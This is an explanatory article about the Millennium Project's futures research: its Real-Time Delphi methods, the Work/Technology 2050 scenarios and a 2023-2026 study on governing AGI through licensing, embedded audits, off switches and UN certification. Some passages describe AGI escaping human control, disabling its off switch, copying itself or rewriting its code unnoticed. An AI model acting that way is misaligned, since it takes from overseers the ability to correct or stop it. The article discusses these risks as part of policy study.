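# The Millennium Project's studies of future work and of governing artificial general intelligence

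## The Millennium Project and how it makes its studies

The Millennium Project is an independent, non-profit think tank in Washington, D.C. It does futures research, the systematic study of what could happen over the coming decades and how people might respond. It collects the judgments of experts in many countries, mostly through online surveys, and uses them to write scenarios and lists of recommended actions. The Millennium Project (2026) reports more than 4,500 participants since its founding in 1996. Two of its studies deal with artificial intelligence. *Work/Technology 2050*, published in 2019, examined how new technology could affect employment by 2050. The second study, which ran from 2023 to 2026, examined how to govern AI that can match people at most mental work.

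### The organisation and its Nodes

Jerome Glenn, a futurist, is the Project's chief executive and the acting chair of its board. He wrote the 2019 report and is the lead author of the later one. In the early 1990s, he and Theodore Gordon, another futurist, studied the feasibility of a permanent body of this kind. The Millennium Project says the US Environmental Protection Agency, the United Nations Development Programme and UNESCO funded the study. The Project formally opened in 1996 under the American Council for the United Nations University. According to its own chronology, it moved to the World Federation of United Nations Associations in 2007 and became a separate non-profit in 2009.

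The Nodes do most of the work outside Washington. A Node is a group of people and institutions, usually in one country, that finds experts for the surveys, translates the questionnaires, conducts interviews and runs workshops. According to The Millennium Project's *Overview*, there are 72 Nodes. A few cover a region or field instead of a country, such as Silicon Valley or the arts and media. The participants volunteer their time, which makes worldwide surveys affordable for a small office. It also means that the makeup of a panel depends heavily on whom the Node chairs know.

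The Millennium Project's *Current and Previous Sponsors* lists a US Army policy institute, the Rockefeller Foundation, General Motors, Shell, Monsanto and several governments, among others, with years but no amounts. The Dubai Future Foundation is a sponsor from 2023 to 2027. The foundation and the Future of Life Institute together paid for the first phase of the study on governing AI. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, so it had a stake in the subject.

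### Three kinds of AI

The Project sorts AI into three classes. Artificial narrow intelligence (ANI) has limited purposes, and the Project counts generative AI, which writes text or makes images on request, as ANI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously on new problems as well as humans or better. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) sets its own goals, independent of human control and beyond human understanding.

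Glenn complained in 2019 that other work on the future of jobs did not distinguish the three. The Millennium Project (2019) compared this to discussing the fax machine and the internet as if they had had the same impact. But the Project's own definition of AGI has varied. The Millennium Project's *AGI global governance Real-Time Delphi* (2023), a survey invitation, defines it by the ability to devise new strategies for new problems at a human level or above. The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, a later page, defines it by performance across most cognitive domains. A system could meet the first definition in a few fields and fail the second, so two panellists who answer the same question about AGI may have different systems in mind.

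### From Delphi to Real-Time Delphi

The Project's main research method is a form of Delphi, a way of surveying experts that researchers at the RAND Corporation began developing in the 1950s. RAND, a think tank, at first worked mainly on defence. Its staff needed forecasts of military technology and had little evidence besides expert opinion.

Gordon's chapter *The Delphi Method*, in the Project's handbook *Futures research methodology* (2009), mentions two known problems with consulting experts in a face-to-face meeting: the loudest person may prevail over the one with the soundest argument, and people hesitate to abandon a stated opinion in front of their peers. RAND had already experimented with pooling the forecasts of horse-racing handicappers, which could be checked against results within a day. Olaf Helmer, Nicholas Rescher, Norman Dalkey and others then devised the Delphi method,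 which keeps the experts apart. Panellists stay anonymous to one another, and the researchers pass their arguments between them. Gordon considers anonymity and feedback the two essential elements of any Delphi study.

Gordon illustrates the classic form with a forecast of the first crewed landing on Mars. In round one, every panellist gives a date. In round two, the researchers show the group the range of dates and ask those at the extremes to reconsider or give reasons. Someone who expects a late landing might write that robots can do everything a crew could. In round three, the researchers send out a summary of these reasons, and panellists may change their dates or rebut the arguments. A fourth round repeats the process with the rebuttals included. The result is a median date, a measure of the spread and a set of reasons. Gordon estimates that a single round takes three weeks and a three-round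 study takes at least three to four months.

Gordon and Pease, in *RT Delphi* (2006), introduced Real-Time Delphi as a faster alternative to conducting a Delphi study in rounds. The Project soon used it for a study of energy. Gordon (2007), in *Energy forecasts using a “Roundless” approach to running a Delphi study*, judged the information as rich as the slower method would have produced, though he was evaluating his own invention.

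For a survey of this kind, the Project's staff draft a questionnaire from reading or interviews, and the Nodes find and invite suitable panellists. Each panellist answers a few questions about their background, then rates the items they feel able to judge and gives reasons. The software shows them the group's average so far and the reasons other panellists have given. Until the deadline, panellists can return as often as they like to read new responses and revise their ratings. The staff then distil the ratings and comments into a report. In the 2023 survey on AGI, the Project promised to publish a list of participants but not to attach names to answers, unless panellists had included their own names in them.

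Suppose ten people rate the effectiveness of a proposed tax credit for firms that retrain workers, on a scale from 0 to 10. The first nine ratings average 5. The tenth person, an economist, gives it a 9 because firms respond quickly to tax incentives, which raises the average to 5.4. She then reads a tax official's comment that firms in his country claimed such a credit for courses they would have run anyway. She lowers her rating to 6 and adds that the credit should cover only new courses. The average ends at 5.1, close to where it started, but the staff now have a better version of the proposal. They cannot tell from the average whether the official's argument changed her mind or whether she disliked being so far from the group.

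### From questions to recommendations

A full study links several such surveys. For *Work/Technology 2050* the Project went through this sequence over three years:

1. The staff reviewed existing research for questions that others had missed or answered poorly.
2. More than 300 experts from over 45 countries took part in a Real-Time Delphi on what scenarios of work in 2050 should contain.
3. Glenn drafted three scenarios, and more than 450 futurists and others reviewed them through three further Delphis.
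4. Nodes gave the scenarios to some 30 workshops in about 20 countries, whose participants proposed strategies.
5. The staff condensed the proposals into actions and sorted them into five fields, and a separate international panel rated the actions in each field.
6. The Project shared the results with government departments in over 50 countries and combined everything in a final report.

Scenarios are stories of how a future could come about, and the workshops test plans against them. The recommendations therefore begin as responses to futures that the Project itself wrote, with corrections from its reviewers. Later panels rate proposals from the workshops and the staff, and panellists can add their own.

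The Project is now following the same pattern in a study of AGI and social coherence by 2035. It defines a coherent world as one where people share enough of a common narrative to feel they belong to the same humanity, even if they are not alike. The first Real-Time Delphi is open until 31 December 2026, an extension Di Berardo (2026) announced on 4 December in *Deadline extended*. The Project will use the answers to develop alternative scenarios for national workshops, then use further Delphis to assess the strategies the workshops recommend. The survey runs on HalnyX, a platform built by the Polish foresight company 4CF, which is also the Project's Poland Node. Futurists, AGI researchers, philosophers, social scientists and other professionals who work on the subject may apply to take part by sending Glenn a paragraph about their work.

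### What research has found about Delphi

Delphi does fairly well against the simplest alternatives. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed the experiments. Delphi groups did better than a simple statistical pooling of individual answers in twelve studies, worse in two and equally well in two. They did better than ordinary group discussion in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two. The review found no consistent advantage over other structured procedures.

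A later experiment found less difference between Delphi and ordinary meetings. Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, randomly assigned 227 students to 44 small groups, eleven for each method. In nominal groups, members write down estimates alone, talk, and then estimate alone again; in prediction markets, they trade contracts whose value depends on the right answer. Each group estimated ten percentages whose correct values were known. Eight specialists consulted in advance had ranked meetings last, but overall the four methods did not differ significantly in accuracy. Delphi matched face-to-face meetings on eight questions and beat them on two, and it was more accurate than a simple average of the estimates people had made beforehand.

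Students guessing at facts for an hour are doing a different task from experts judging the year 2050, and evidence on long-range forecasts is scarce. According to *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of techniques that AI developers could borrow from other industries, there seems to be only one study of Delphi's long-term accuracy. Gordon informally reviewed the forecast that he and Helmer had published at RAND in 1964, with 82 panellists who included Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. He counts oral contraceptives, organ transplants and automated translation among the hits, and controlled fusion power, limited weather control and a crewed landing on Mars among the misses. The list cannot show whether the method helped, because it has no rival forecast from the same year for comparison.

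Removing the rounds has been carefully tested once, in medicine. Quirke, Battin and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Round versus Real-Time Delphi survey approach for achieving consensus*, randomised 222 parents, health workers and researchers to a three-round or a real-time survey. The panellists rated which results matter most in trials of treatments for newborns with a serious brain condition. In the real-time group, 83 per cent completed the survey, against 54 per cent who completed all three rounds, which is harder to do. The groups' verdicts differed on about a quarter of the 92 items; in each case, one group had reached agreement and the other had not. The real-time group agreed to include 65 items and the three-round group 50.

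In that trial, most people in the real-time group never changed a rating. Among those who joined after the first 17, about 86 per cent of scores did not change. Among the people who did revise, those who arrived late moved closer to the group's final average than those who arrived early. These results matter for the Project's surveys because a real-time panel may contain less debate than its design allows for, and the order of arrival can influence the result. The trial measured agreement, so it does not show which version is more accurate.

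Who takes part is a harder problem, and researchers have described its risks more often than they have measured them. Nasa, Schultz and Battaglini (2026), in *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned*, warn that organisers who recruit through professional networks can end up with people of similar background, whose agreement then looks more impressive than it is. They add that organisers can steer a panel by how they word items and summarise comments, and that a visible majority influences even anonymous members. In *Development of routine-data-compatible quality indicators for the management of osteoarthritis*, a Delphi study on arthritis care, the organisers suspected that mainly people with a particular motivation had joined. The same suspicion applies to a survey about AGI, since people who think the idea is empty have little reason to answer questions about regulating it.

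Drop-out could make this worse. *Using the Delphi Technique to Determine Which Outcomes to Measure* cautions that if people with minority views leave first, the remaining panel will show more agreement than the original one held. But *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, a review of published studies, found that the reasons for leaving are unclear and little researched. Real-Time Delphi has no rounds, so the equivalent of dropping out is to answer on the first day, when there are hardly any comments to read, and never return.

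Defenders of the method accept much of this. Gordon writes that a Delphi represents the opinion of its particular panel and does not predict what a larger population, or even a second panel, would answer. He thinks it is probably no more accurate about the future than any expert. Its value, he argues, lies in the ideas it produces and the reasons for disagreement, and he knows of no better way to collect them. Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2007), in *Methods to Elicit Forecasts from Groups*, also count the written reasons as an advantage over prediction markets, which yield only a price, but they note the risk of conformity. This is a good defence, but if a panel is a source of ideas, a high average rating is a reason to look at a proposal and only weak evidence that the proposal would work.

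The scenarios call for the same caution, because readers easily take them for forecasts. *2050 Global Normative Scenarios* (Glenn and Gordon, 1999) described a world that participants would prefer to see. They had first ranked the norms it should satisfy, putting environmental sustainability at the top, followed by plenty, global ethics and peace. In the scenarios' 2050, software translates between languages, people tell machines what they want and the machines do it, and nearly 250,000 people work in space. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose website republished the text in 2002, called the scenarios insightful but objected to the dates, writing that such changes "will arrive much earlier in my view". He was right about translation and talking machines, which arrived decades before the scenario's date, but its colonies on the Moon and Mars do not yet exist.

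## Work/Technology 2050: three scenarios and 93 actions

In the preface to *Work/Technology 2050*, Glenn accepts the common argument that each past technological revolution created more jobs than it destroyed, but gives seven reasons to expect a different outcome this time. Most concern speed, such as faster change, few pauses in which people can adjust, and the internet spreading each new technique everywhere at once. The last is that machines can learn how someone does a job and then do it better. Speed alone suggests a rougher transition, with no fewer jobs at the end of it. Only machines that learn would threaten the new jobs as well, so the argument depends largely on how capable AI becomes.

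### From workshops to ratings

The workshops on Glenn's scenarios produced over 250 suggestions, which the staff condensed into 93 actions. Five panels rated the actions in separate Real-Time Delphis on education (20 actions), government (22), business and labour (19), culture (17), and science and technology (15). Panellists proposed another 118 actions, which appear without ratings in the pre-publication draft of The Millennium Project's *Work/Technology 2050* (2019).

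Sources disagree on how many countries held workshops. The draft gives 18, plus one European regional workshop, but its list names 19. The published edition gives about 20, as does Erwin in *Additional Reading*, a short summary for the Association of Professional Futurists. In the magazine Human Futures (2020), Mara Di Berardo of the Project's Italian Node gives 19, and the reviewer Leopold Mureithi gives 29, probably by mistake.

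Few Africans took part in the workshops or the panels. South Africa is the only country south of the Sahara on the draft's list of workshops. Across four of the five panels, Africans held only 24 of 580 places, not counting North Africans, whom the Project groups with the Middle East. Yet in Glenn's bleakest scenario, Africa is one of the regions where population grows faster than jobs.

It is hard to establish what the reviewers changed in Glenn's three scenarios. An earlier version, The Millennium Project's *Three Alternative Scenarios of Work/Technology 2050* (2016), has the same plots, workforce figures and date for AGI as the 2019 version. By 2019 Glenn had raised the deaths from bioterrorism in one scenario from over 2 million to at least 25 million, and had added Mumbai, Kinshasa and Cairo to the cities where armed robots massacre protesters. More usefully, he had changed the line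 blurred by computer-game characters that set their own goals, from the one between AI and AGI to the one between AGI and ASI. These changes cannot safely be credited to the panels, because the 2016 version's list of steps places that version after their feedback, and most of their influence probably came earlier.

### Three ways to 2050

In *It's Complicated – A Mixed Bag*, companies hoard $7–10 trillion after the 2008 financial crisis and invest it in the early 2020s, especially in biotechnology. Synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms for human purposes, becomes a major employer. Trade unions and some entrepreneurs press for machines that assist workers instead of replacing them, and unions run databases of coming vacancies so that people can retrain before their jobs disappear. Automation also slows because people without wages cannot buy what the machines make. In the mid-2030s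 AGI begins to learn faster than people can retrain, and unemployment rises again. By then, many governments can afford some form of basic income, a regular payment to everyone, but about a billion people never adjust.

*Political/Economic Turmoil – Future Despair* begins with politicians who are too absorbed in short-term quarrels to plan for automation. Robots and 3D printers let countries make goods at home, which wipes out the advantage of cheap labour in Asia and Africa by the early 2030s. Exports fall, and the unemployed, who have no basic income, buy less, which slows the economy further. Organised crime grows to more than 15 per cent of the world economy, and in 2035 a single terrorist kills over 125 million people with a synthetic-biology attack. Many countries accept martial law.

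In *If Humans Were Free – The Self-Actualization Economy*, governments study the effects of AGI in advance and phase in a basic income. From the 2030s, AGI manages much of the world's infrastructure. This lowers the cost of living, and new taxes raise revenue. With a secure income, people choose work because it interests them. Most work for themselves, and their AI agents look for opportunities while the people sleep. Artists, film-makers and advertisers help persuade the public that a person's worth does not depend on having a job.

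Each scenario divides a world workforce of 6 billion into four groups. One group works in the informal economy, outside tax and labour rules.

| Scenario | Employed (billions) | Self-employed | Informal economy | Unemployed or in transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed bag | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Turmoil | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Self-actualization | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The mixed and hopeful scenarios both have 4 billion people in formal work. In the hopeful one, a billion more of them are self-employed, and Glenn describes the last billion as in transition to self-employment rather than unemployed. The two scenarios therefore differ less in how many people work than in whether they have a secure income and like working for themselves.

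In the executive summary, The Millennium Project warns that half the world could be unemployed by 2050, a view it attributes to "a growing body of artificial intelligence experts" without naming any. Unless informal workers also count as unemployed, that is worse than its own worst case, the turmoil scenario, in which a third of the workforce is unemployed or in transition.

AGI arrives in the 2030s in all three scenarios, which differ in how well people prepare for it. In the hopeful scenario, a campaign to stop AGI research fails but pushes developers to cooperate, and the ASI that follows works with humanity. In the turmoil scenario, developers leave out most safeguards, AGI escapes human control, and by 2050 people suspect that ASI is behind events they cannot explain. In the mixed scenario, a few disasters occur around 2040, and volunteer hackers contain them. The workshops had no scenario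 in which AGI arrived in the 2020s or never arrived.

All three stories also include the International Science and Technology Organization (ISTO), which Glenn invented. It regulates technology by publishing forecasts, risks and evidence online, on the theory that laws are too slow and bans drive research underground. This works tolerably in the mixed scenario and well in the hopeful one. In the turmoil scenario, treaties and the UN Security Council back ISTO, but information warfare on its online systems makes them impossible to trust. Hackers are also active in the other two scenarios, and Glenn does not explain what protects ISTO there.

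The Project then put ISTO to two panels as a real proposal. The science panel gave it 6.89 out of 10 for effectiveness and 6.13 for feasibility. One panellist thought it was too exposed to fraud and disinformation. Another pointed out that early warnings about climate change had not led politicians to act.

### Paying for a basic income

The hopeful scenario depends on a basic income that governments can afford, and Glenn gives enough figures to check parts of it. Averaged across countries, the money comes from nine new sources:

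- the reduction of tax havens (20 per cent)
- value-added tax (12)
- carbon and other pollution taxes (11)
- a tax on wealth from new technologies (11)
- robot licences and taxes (11)
- leases and taxes on natural resources (10)
- a tax on international financial transfers (9)
- a minimum corporate tax (9)
- state shareholdings in companies (7)

These shares add up to 100 per cent. In 2016 they added up to 99 per cent, with robots at 10. But Glenn never states the total amount, so readers cannot tell whether the money would be enough.

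In the same scenario, renewable energy has made revenue from one of the sources, carbon taxes, nearly negligible by 2050. The end of tax havens brings home $18 trillion, but that is a stock of wealth, not a yearly income. A one-off tax of 35 per cent on all of it would raise $6.3 trillion, less than the cost of one year of the American scheme in the story.

That scheme fails in Congress in 2025. It would have used a 35 per cent flat tax to pay $20,000 a year to each of about 345 million people. Opponents put the cost at about $6.7 trillion, roughly the whole federal budget, though the multiplication gives $6.9 trillion. Supporters answer that children could receive a quarter of the adult amount, so a family of four would get $50,000 instead of $80,000. Since children are a little over a fifth of the US population, the lower rate for them would reduce the total to about $5.8 trillion. To raise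 this at 35 per cent, the government would need about $16.5 trillion of taxable income for these payments alone, more than half of what the US economy produced in 2025. Supporters also expect savings from merging welfare programmes, but Glenn puts no figure on them.

Congress changes its mind in the early 2030s because living costs have begun to fall. Glenn lists plausible causes, including unpaid robots, AI-managed transport, cheaper energy and meat grown without animals. He does not estimate how far prices fall, and he leaves out the price of land, which cheaper construction would not lower. The average cost of basic needs worldwide drops below $10,000 a year per person, partly because medical care, education, energy and urban transport are free. The nine sources pay only for the basic income, so these services would need other funding.

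The worldwide figure also implies a large transfer. The UN expects about 9.7 billion people in 2050, and paying each of them $10,000 would cost $97 trillion, about four fifths of world output in 2025. If the world economy grew by 3 per cent a year until 2050, the payments would still equal about 40 per cent of output, a larger share than rich countries now collect, on average, in all their taxes. Lower payments for children would reduce the total, but the scheme would still be far larger than any existing welfare programme.

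The assumption that a basic income would become sustainable in the mid-2030s has little support. In the scenario, studies point to that date, but The Millennium Project admits in its conclusions that no country had made a cash-flow projection to show when and how a basic income would become sustainable.

The panels were also cautious about basic income. The business panel rated a national basic income, "when financially sustainable", 3.37 out of 5 for effectiveness and 2.97 for feasibility. The government panel rated international coordination to stop people from migrating to countries that pay a basic income 5.07 out of 10 for feasibility, the lowest on its list. One panellist opposed such coordination, arguing that migration to a country with a successful basic income would show the rest of the world that the policy worked.

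### The highest and lowest ratings

The education, business and culture panels rated actions from 1 to 5. The government and science panels used 1 to 10, because participants had asked for a wider scale. The last column of the table converts the effectiveness ratings to a common scale from 0 (the lowest possible rating) to 100 (the highest).

| Field | Action rated most effective | Scale | Effectiveness | Feasibility | Effectiveness (0–100) |
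|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Focus more on creativity, critical thinking, ethics and self-employment | 1–5 | 4.18 | 3.26 | 79 |
| Science and technology | Have leading scientists explain science and future technology to the public | 1–10 | 7.41 | 6.69 | 71 |
| Government | Set up an independent national agency to forecast and assess technology | 1–10 | 7.12 | 6.51 | 68 |
| Culture | Turn libraries, museums and old post offices into creative hubs | 1–5 | 3.69 | 3.51 | 67 |
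| Business and labour | Create ethical, aesthetic and social value besides economic value | 1–5 | 3.57 | 3.03 | 64 |

Different people rated each list, and people use a five-point scale differently from a ten-point one, so comparisons between fields are rough even after conversion.

The executive summary lists the five actions rated most effective in each field. All 25 match the tables, but the selection ignores feasibility. In government, a global system for sharing knowledge, technology and labour came fifth, with 6.91 for effectiveness and 5.59 for feasibility. An online platform where citizens offer their skills for hire came sixth, with 6.86 for effectiveness and 7.17 for feasibility, the highest feasibility rating on the list. The summary omits the platform, though a minister looking for something practical would want it. The draft's tables give neither the spread of opinion nor the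 number of people who rated each action, so a gap of 0.05 in effectiveness means very little.

The lowest ratings are more informative because they cast doubt on the Project's own hopeful scenario. A tax on robots and other new technologies got 5.84, the lowest effectiveness rating of the 22 government actions. In business and labour, four of the five lowest-rated actions come from the hopeful scenario: a World Cyber Game about self-employment (2.64 out of 5), a World Billionaires Club for philanthropy (2.76), advertisements with hidden messages about new kinds of work (2.84) and crowdfunding to spread wealth (2.88). The mixed scenario has a similar weakness because it relies on synthetic biology for jobs. One member of the science panel complained of "wild assertions" about synthetic biology "without any real analysis".

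One government action was to set international standards for narrow and general AI and create a system to enforce them, perhaps similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. This anticipated the Project's later work on AGI. The panel rated the action 6.72 for effectiveness, tenth of 22, and 5.62 for feasibility, fourth from the bottom. A supporter asked readers to imagine the world without nuclear standards. Critics replied that AI research is much easier to enter than nuclear energy, and that countries might join and then conceal their projects, as they said Iraq had done. One panellist thought cooperation might require an AI disaster on the scale of Hiroshima. Another preferred the World Trade Organization as a model because, in their view, the IAEA cannot enforce anything. The science panel rated a similar proposal, for the transition from narrow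 AI to AGI, 7.08 for effectiveness and 5.83 for feasibility.

### The scenarios' dates so far

A wrong date does not refute a scenario, because scenarios are not forecasts. But workshop participants planned around these scenarios, so it matters whether the scenarios' early steps resemble what happened.

In the turmoil scenario, average world unemployment passes 15–20 per cent in the early 2020s. The International Labour Organization estimates that actual unemployment peaked below 7 per cent in 2020, during the pandemic, and then fell to about 5 per cent. The forecast also fits badly with the rest of the scenario, in which technology begins to destroy businesses dramatically only in the late 2020s. Glenn had put the figure at 15 per cent in 2016 and raised it as the early 2020s approached. The mixed scenario has a devastating world recession in 2021, caused by a failure to learn from 2008.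 A deep recession did come in 2020, but the pandemic caused it.

Other details have proved more accurate. Narrow AI became widespread around 2025, as in the mixed scenario, and campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI drew wide attention in the mid-2020s, as in the hopeful one. Glenn's figures for the US population and federal spending in 2025 were close to the actual totals of about 342 million people and $7 trillion. It is still uncertain whether AGI will arrive in the 2030s, but at the end of 2026 that forecast looks cautious, since AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

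The scenarios' account of basic income already conflicted with events when the report came out. In the mixed scenario, Finland and Switzerland pioneer basic income, and in the hopeful one, both run successful experiments. But Swiss voters had rejected a basic income by more than three to one on 5 June 2016, five days before the date on the Project's earlier version, and the 2019 text does not mention the vote. Finland paid a basic income to 2,000 unemployed people in 2017 and 2018 and then ended the trial. The recipients reported greater well-being, but the effect on employment was small.

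### Reviews

Mureithi, of the University of Nairobi, reviewed the report favourably in Human Futures, a World Futures Studies Federation publication of which he is a review editor. The same issue carried an article by Glenn presenting the study. Mureithi finds each scenario plausible and consistent and praises the discussion of effectiveness and feasibility. His main objection is that Glenn does not acknowledge how institutions in some countries could prevent a basic income. This is fair to the hopeful scenario, where the main political obstacle is one lost vote in Congress, but less fair to the mixed scenario, in which recessions force some governments to cut payments and migrants come into conflict with local people. Mureithi also calls the report "near-impossible to fault" because it mostly narrates what the Project did. That is too generous, since the budget for the basic income can be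 criticised whatever one thinks of the method.

Di Berardo, who was part of the Project, thought the next step should be to define who would carry out the actions, at what level and how. Panellists disagreed about this even for the most highly rated government action, the technology forecasting agency. Some wanted it to be independent, others wanted it inside a labour ministry, and others wanted it run by Europe as a whole.

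## The study of how to govern AGI, 2023 to 2026

After *Work/Technology 2050*, which described prepared and unprepared worlds, the Project's next large study was about how to prepare for AGI. In 2023 the Project collected the views of AI leaders and then surveyed a wider panel about possible rules. From 2024 it worked on scenarios to 2035, and it published them in August 2026.

*Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), The Millennium Project's report on the survey, explains the reasoning behind the study. People may be unable to control directly how artificial superintelligence emerges, but governments can regulate how companies create, license and use AGI. Without such rules, many AGIs belonging to rival states and companies could keep rewriting their own code, interact with one another and give rise to superintelligences that nobody understands or even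 notices. This argument depends on whether an AGI's safeguards would survive once it began to change itself.

### Phase 1: the views of 55 AI leaders

A steering committee at the Project wrote 22 questions and chose 55 AI experts and public figures from the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Canada, the European Union and Russia. The questions concern how AGI might develop, what values it should follow and how states could govern and control it. They include whether AGIs should have rights and how to keep organised criminals from obtaining AGI.

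According to The Millennium Project's *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023), the Project interviewed some of the 55 contributors, received written answers from others and took the views of the rest from statements online. Its press release of August 2026 misleadingly mentions only "interviews with 55 leading AI thinkers". Sam Altman's entry on how AGI will develop largely repeats an essay that OpenAI, where he is chief executive, published in February 2023. Phase 1 is best read as an anthology, in which the contributors do not reply to one another.

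The experts disagreed about when AGI might arrive. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thought it was possible in a few years, maybe within a decade. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had expected it to take 20 to 50 years but now thought it might take 20 or less, and he would not rule out five. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expected the missing ideas to take at least a decade to emerge and perhaps another decade to work at scale. People plan at many levels at once, and Russell said nobody knew how to make machines do the same. He gave the example of AlphaGo, which looks 50 or 60 moves ahead in the board game Go. A robot that used the same method and sent a command to its motors every millisecond would see only about 50 milliseconds ahead.

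They also disagree about how to build AGI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought that a system trained to predict the next piece of text could surpass human intelligence, perhaps with a small addition. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, thought the likely path was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, wanted developers to abandon both generative models and reinforcement learning in favor of systems that learn how the world works by observing it.

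Ben Goertzel, who heads the AI network SingularityNET, thought developers could assemble AGI from parts that essentially already existed. He saw decentralised networks as an alternative to the technology giants and powerful states. Paul Werbos, formerly of the US National Science Foundation, feared that uncontrolled market competition would produce swarms of apps like locusts. If AGI requires ever larger models, regulators can watch the few data centres able to train them, but a network of small components would be much harder to watch.

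### Phase 2: who answered

The Real-Time Delphi ran from 15 November to 31 December 2023. The Project wanted politicians, lawyers, diplomats, futurists and ethicists as well as AI specialists, so its Nodes recruited a broader panel.

The published counts of this panel conflict. The Millennium Project's 2024 report says that 338 people from 65 countries signed in and that 229 of them answered at least one question, but it also says that 113 of the 338 gave no answers, which leaves 225. The Millennium Project's *Future AI* (2026) describes a survey of 335 people, while Di Berardo's *Insights on AGI at the XVI HSE International Academic Conference* (2026) gives 225 experts from 65 countries. Probably about 335 people opened the questionnaire and about 225 answered some of it. The figure of 65 countries applies to the larger group, since the list of participants in the 2024 report covers only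 47.

Of those who stated their gender, 76 per cent were men. Europeans made up 39 per cent of the panel and Africans 3 per cent. The list of participants includes Russell, three people from the Project itself (Glenn, Gordon and Di Berardo) and five from LKS, a Basque consultancy.

### What the panel wanted

Panellists rated 41 possible requirements on a scale up to 10, and the Project reported what share gave each one a 9 or 10. The first question concerned a UN agency that would certify how countries license non-military AGI. The shares were:

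- a human and automatic ability to turn off an AGI that breaks its operating rules (70 per cent)
- compliance with a possible UN convention on AGI (57)
- enough agility to anticipate and adapt to changes in AGI (56)
- a clear distinction between governing AGI and governing narrow AI (49)
- national licensing procedures (39)
- an independent monitoring system modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (38)
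- audit software embedded in every AGI, which would report continuously to national regulators (29)

National licensing is central to the Project's proposal, yet it came fifth of seven. The share leaves out panellists who gave an 8, and the Project did not publish averages, so a low share does not amount to rejection.

In the other questions, respondents most strongly supported rules that an AGI must not disable a human-controlled off switch (75 per cent) and must identify itself as AI, never as a person (74 per cent). Human supervision of an AGI that improves or copies itself got only 41 per cent, though it addresses the study's central concern most directly. The wording may have lowered the score, since respondents who wanted to ban self-improvement altogether could have rated it low.

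The Project's executive summary recommends measures with little regard to these scores. It includes the embedded audit software and learning from the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Learning from the treaties had the lowest share of all, 28 per cent, below the 31 per cent for a blank category called "Others". The summary omits the off switch, which 70 per cent of panellists had rated 9 or 10. The nearest recommendations are software that pauses an AGI after unexpected behaviour and a rule against an AGI operating its own power switch, but neither requires a switch that people can use.

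High scores don't guarantee quality either. About 60 per cent of panellists gave a 9 or 10 to respecting Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, and the Project recommends doing so. But one panellist pointed out that the laws are a plot device, and that Asimov repeatedly exploited their contradictions in his fiction.

### From developer to licence to UN certificate

Put together, the recommendations describe a chain of approval:

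1. The developer builds in the required safeguards and proves in an initial audit that the AGI is safe and follows recognised values. Auditors also check the training material for bias.
2. A national agency examines the audit, the developer's security and its vetting of staff, and then grants a licence.
3. A UN AGI Agency certifies the national licensing procedure.
4. Once the AGI is in use, embedded software reports to the national agency, which is linked to the UN agency. Inspectors make unannounced visits, and users keep a log, like an aircraft's flight recorder, from which investigators can reconstruct decisions.
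5. If a developer or user seriously and repeatedly breaks the rules, governments and the UN agency can intercept deliveries of chips and restrict electricity.

The third step is ambiguous. In most of the text, the UN agency certifies a country's procedures, as an accreditation body might approve a laboratory. But one requirement refers to UN certification "of a national license", which could mean that the agency reviews every system. The agency could certify procedures with a modest staff, but reviewing every system would require many of the world's scarce AI specialists.

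The chain also covers only non-military systems. One panellist asked how a civilian agency could stop armies from spreading AGI, and another expected AGI to come first from unregulated military research. An agency confined to civilian systems could hardly deter AGI arms races, yet 66 per cent rated the ability to do so 9 or 10.

The Millennium Project's *Briefing Sheet on Governing AGI* (2024) applies the national step to the United States. It calls for draft legislation to create a licensing system and to let the National Institute of Standards and Technology prepare simulations that test an AGI before it gets a licence.

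### The panel's objections

Many panellists doubted that the UN could enforce anything. They noted that international bodies had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and land mines, which inspectors can at least see. Supporters replied that the danger is common to all countries and that national governments would do most of the enforcing. One supporter offered civil aviation as a model, with national rules, licences and spot checks under UN coordination. The comparison is imperfect because a country can refuse to let an unsafe aircraft land but has much less power over an AGI that operates from abroad through the internet.

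Panellists also worried about secret development. One argued that compulsory registration would lead developers to hide their work, so governments should instead offer early access to the best chips to those who accept monitoring. However, this would also speed up the work that regulators were trying to supervise. Another panellist thought enforcement hopeless because anyone with a powerful gaming computer could develop AI. That is true of small models, but training the strongest ones requires large data centres. Others suggested tracking chip shipments and energy use, or watching for early signs of superintelligence.

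Critics of the popular off switch warned that an attacker could trigger it, or an operator could do so by mistake, and that a sudden shutdown could be deadly if a hospital depended on the AGI. One proposed remedy was to switch off individual modules instead of the whole system. This would limit the damage from a false alarm, but operators would need to know which module was at fault.

The hardest objection is that the first step of the chain depends on proof of safety. Panellists called "safety" too vague and asked how anyone could prove that an AGI shares human values when people cannot prove this about one another. Auditors could read only a small part of the training data, which may run to trillions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process. The best reply was to begin with "red lines", such as an AGI copying itself or advising terrorists on biological weapons, and require formal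 proof that the AGI will not cross them. This narrows the problem considerably, though a developer would still have to define "advising terrorists" precisely enough for a proof.

### Five models of global governance

The panel also rated the effectiveness of five models for governing AGI, from very low to very high. The most popular was a TransInstitution, Glenn's term for a body in which governments, companies, universities and NGOs take part and none has sole control. Under this model, narrow AI systems would each check particular requirements and report to the people in charge. In another model, a UN AGI Agency would lead and share tasks with the International Telecommunication Union, the World Trade Organization and the UN Development Programme. A third would let AGI emerge, without an owner, from the work of many developers, as on SingularityNET.

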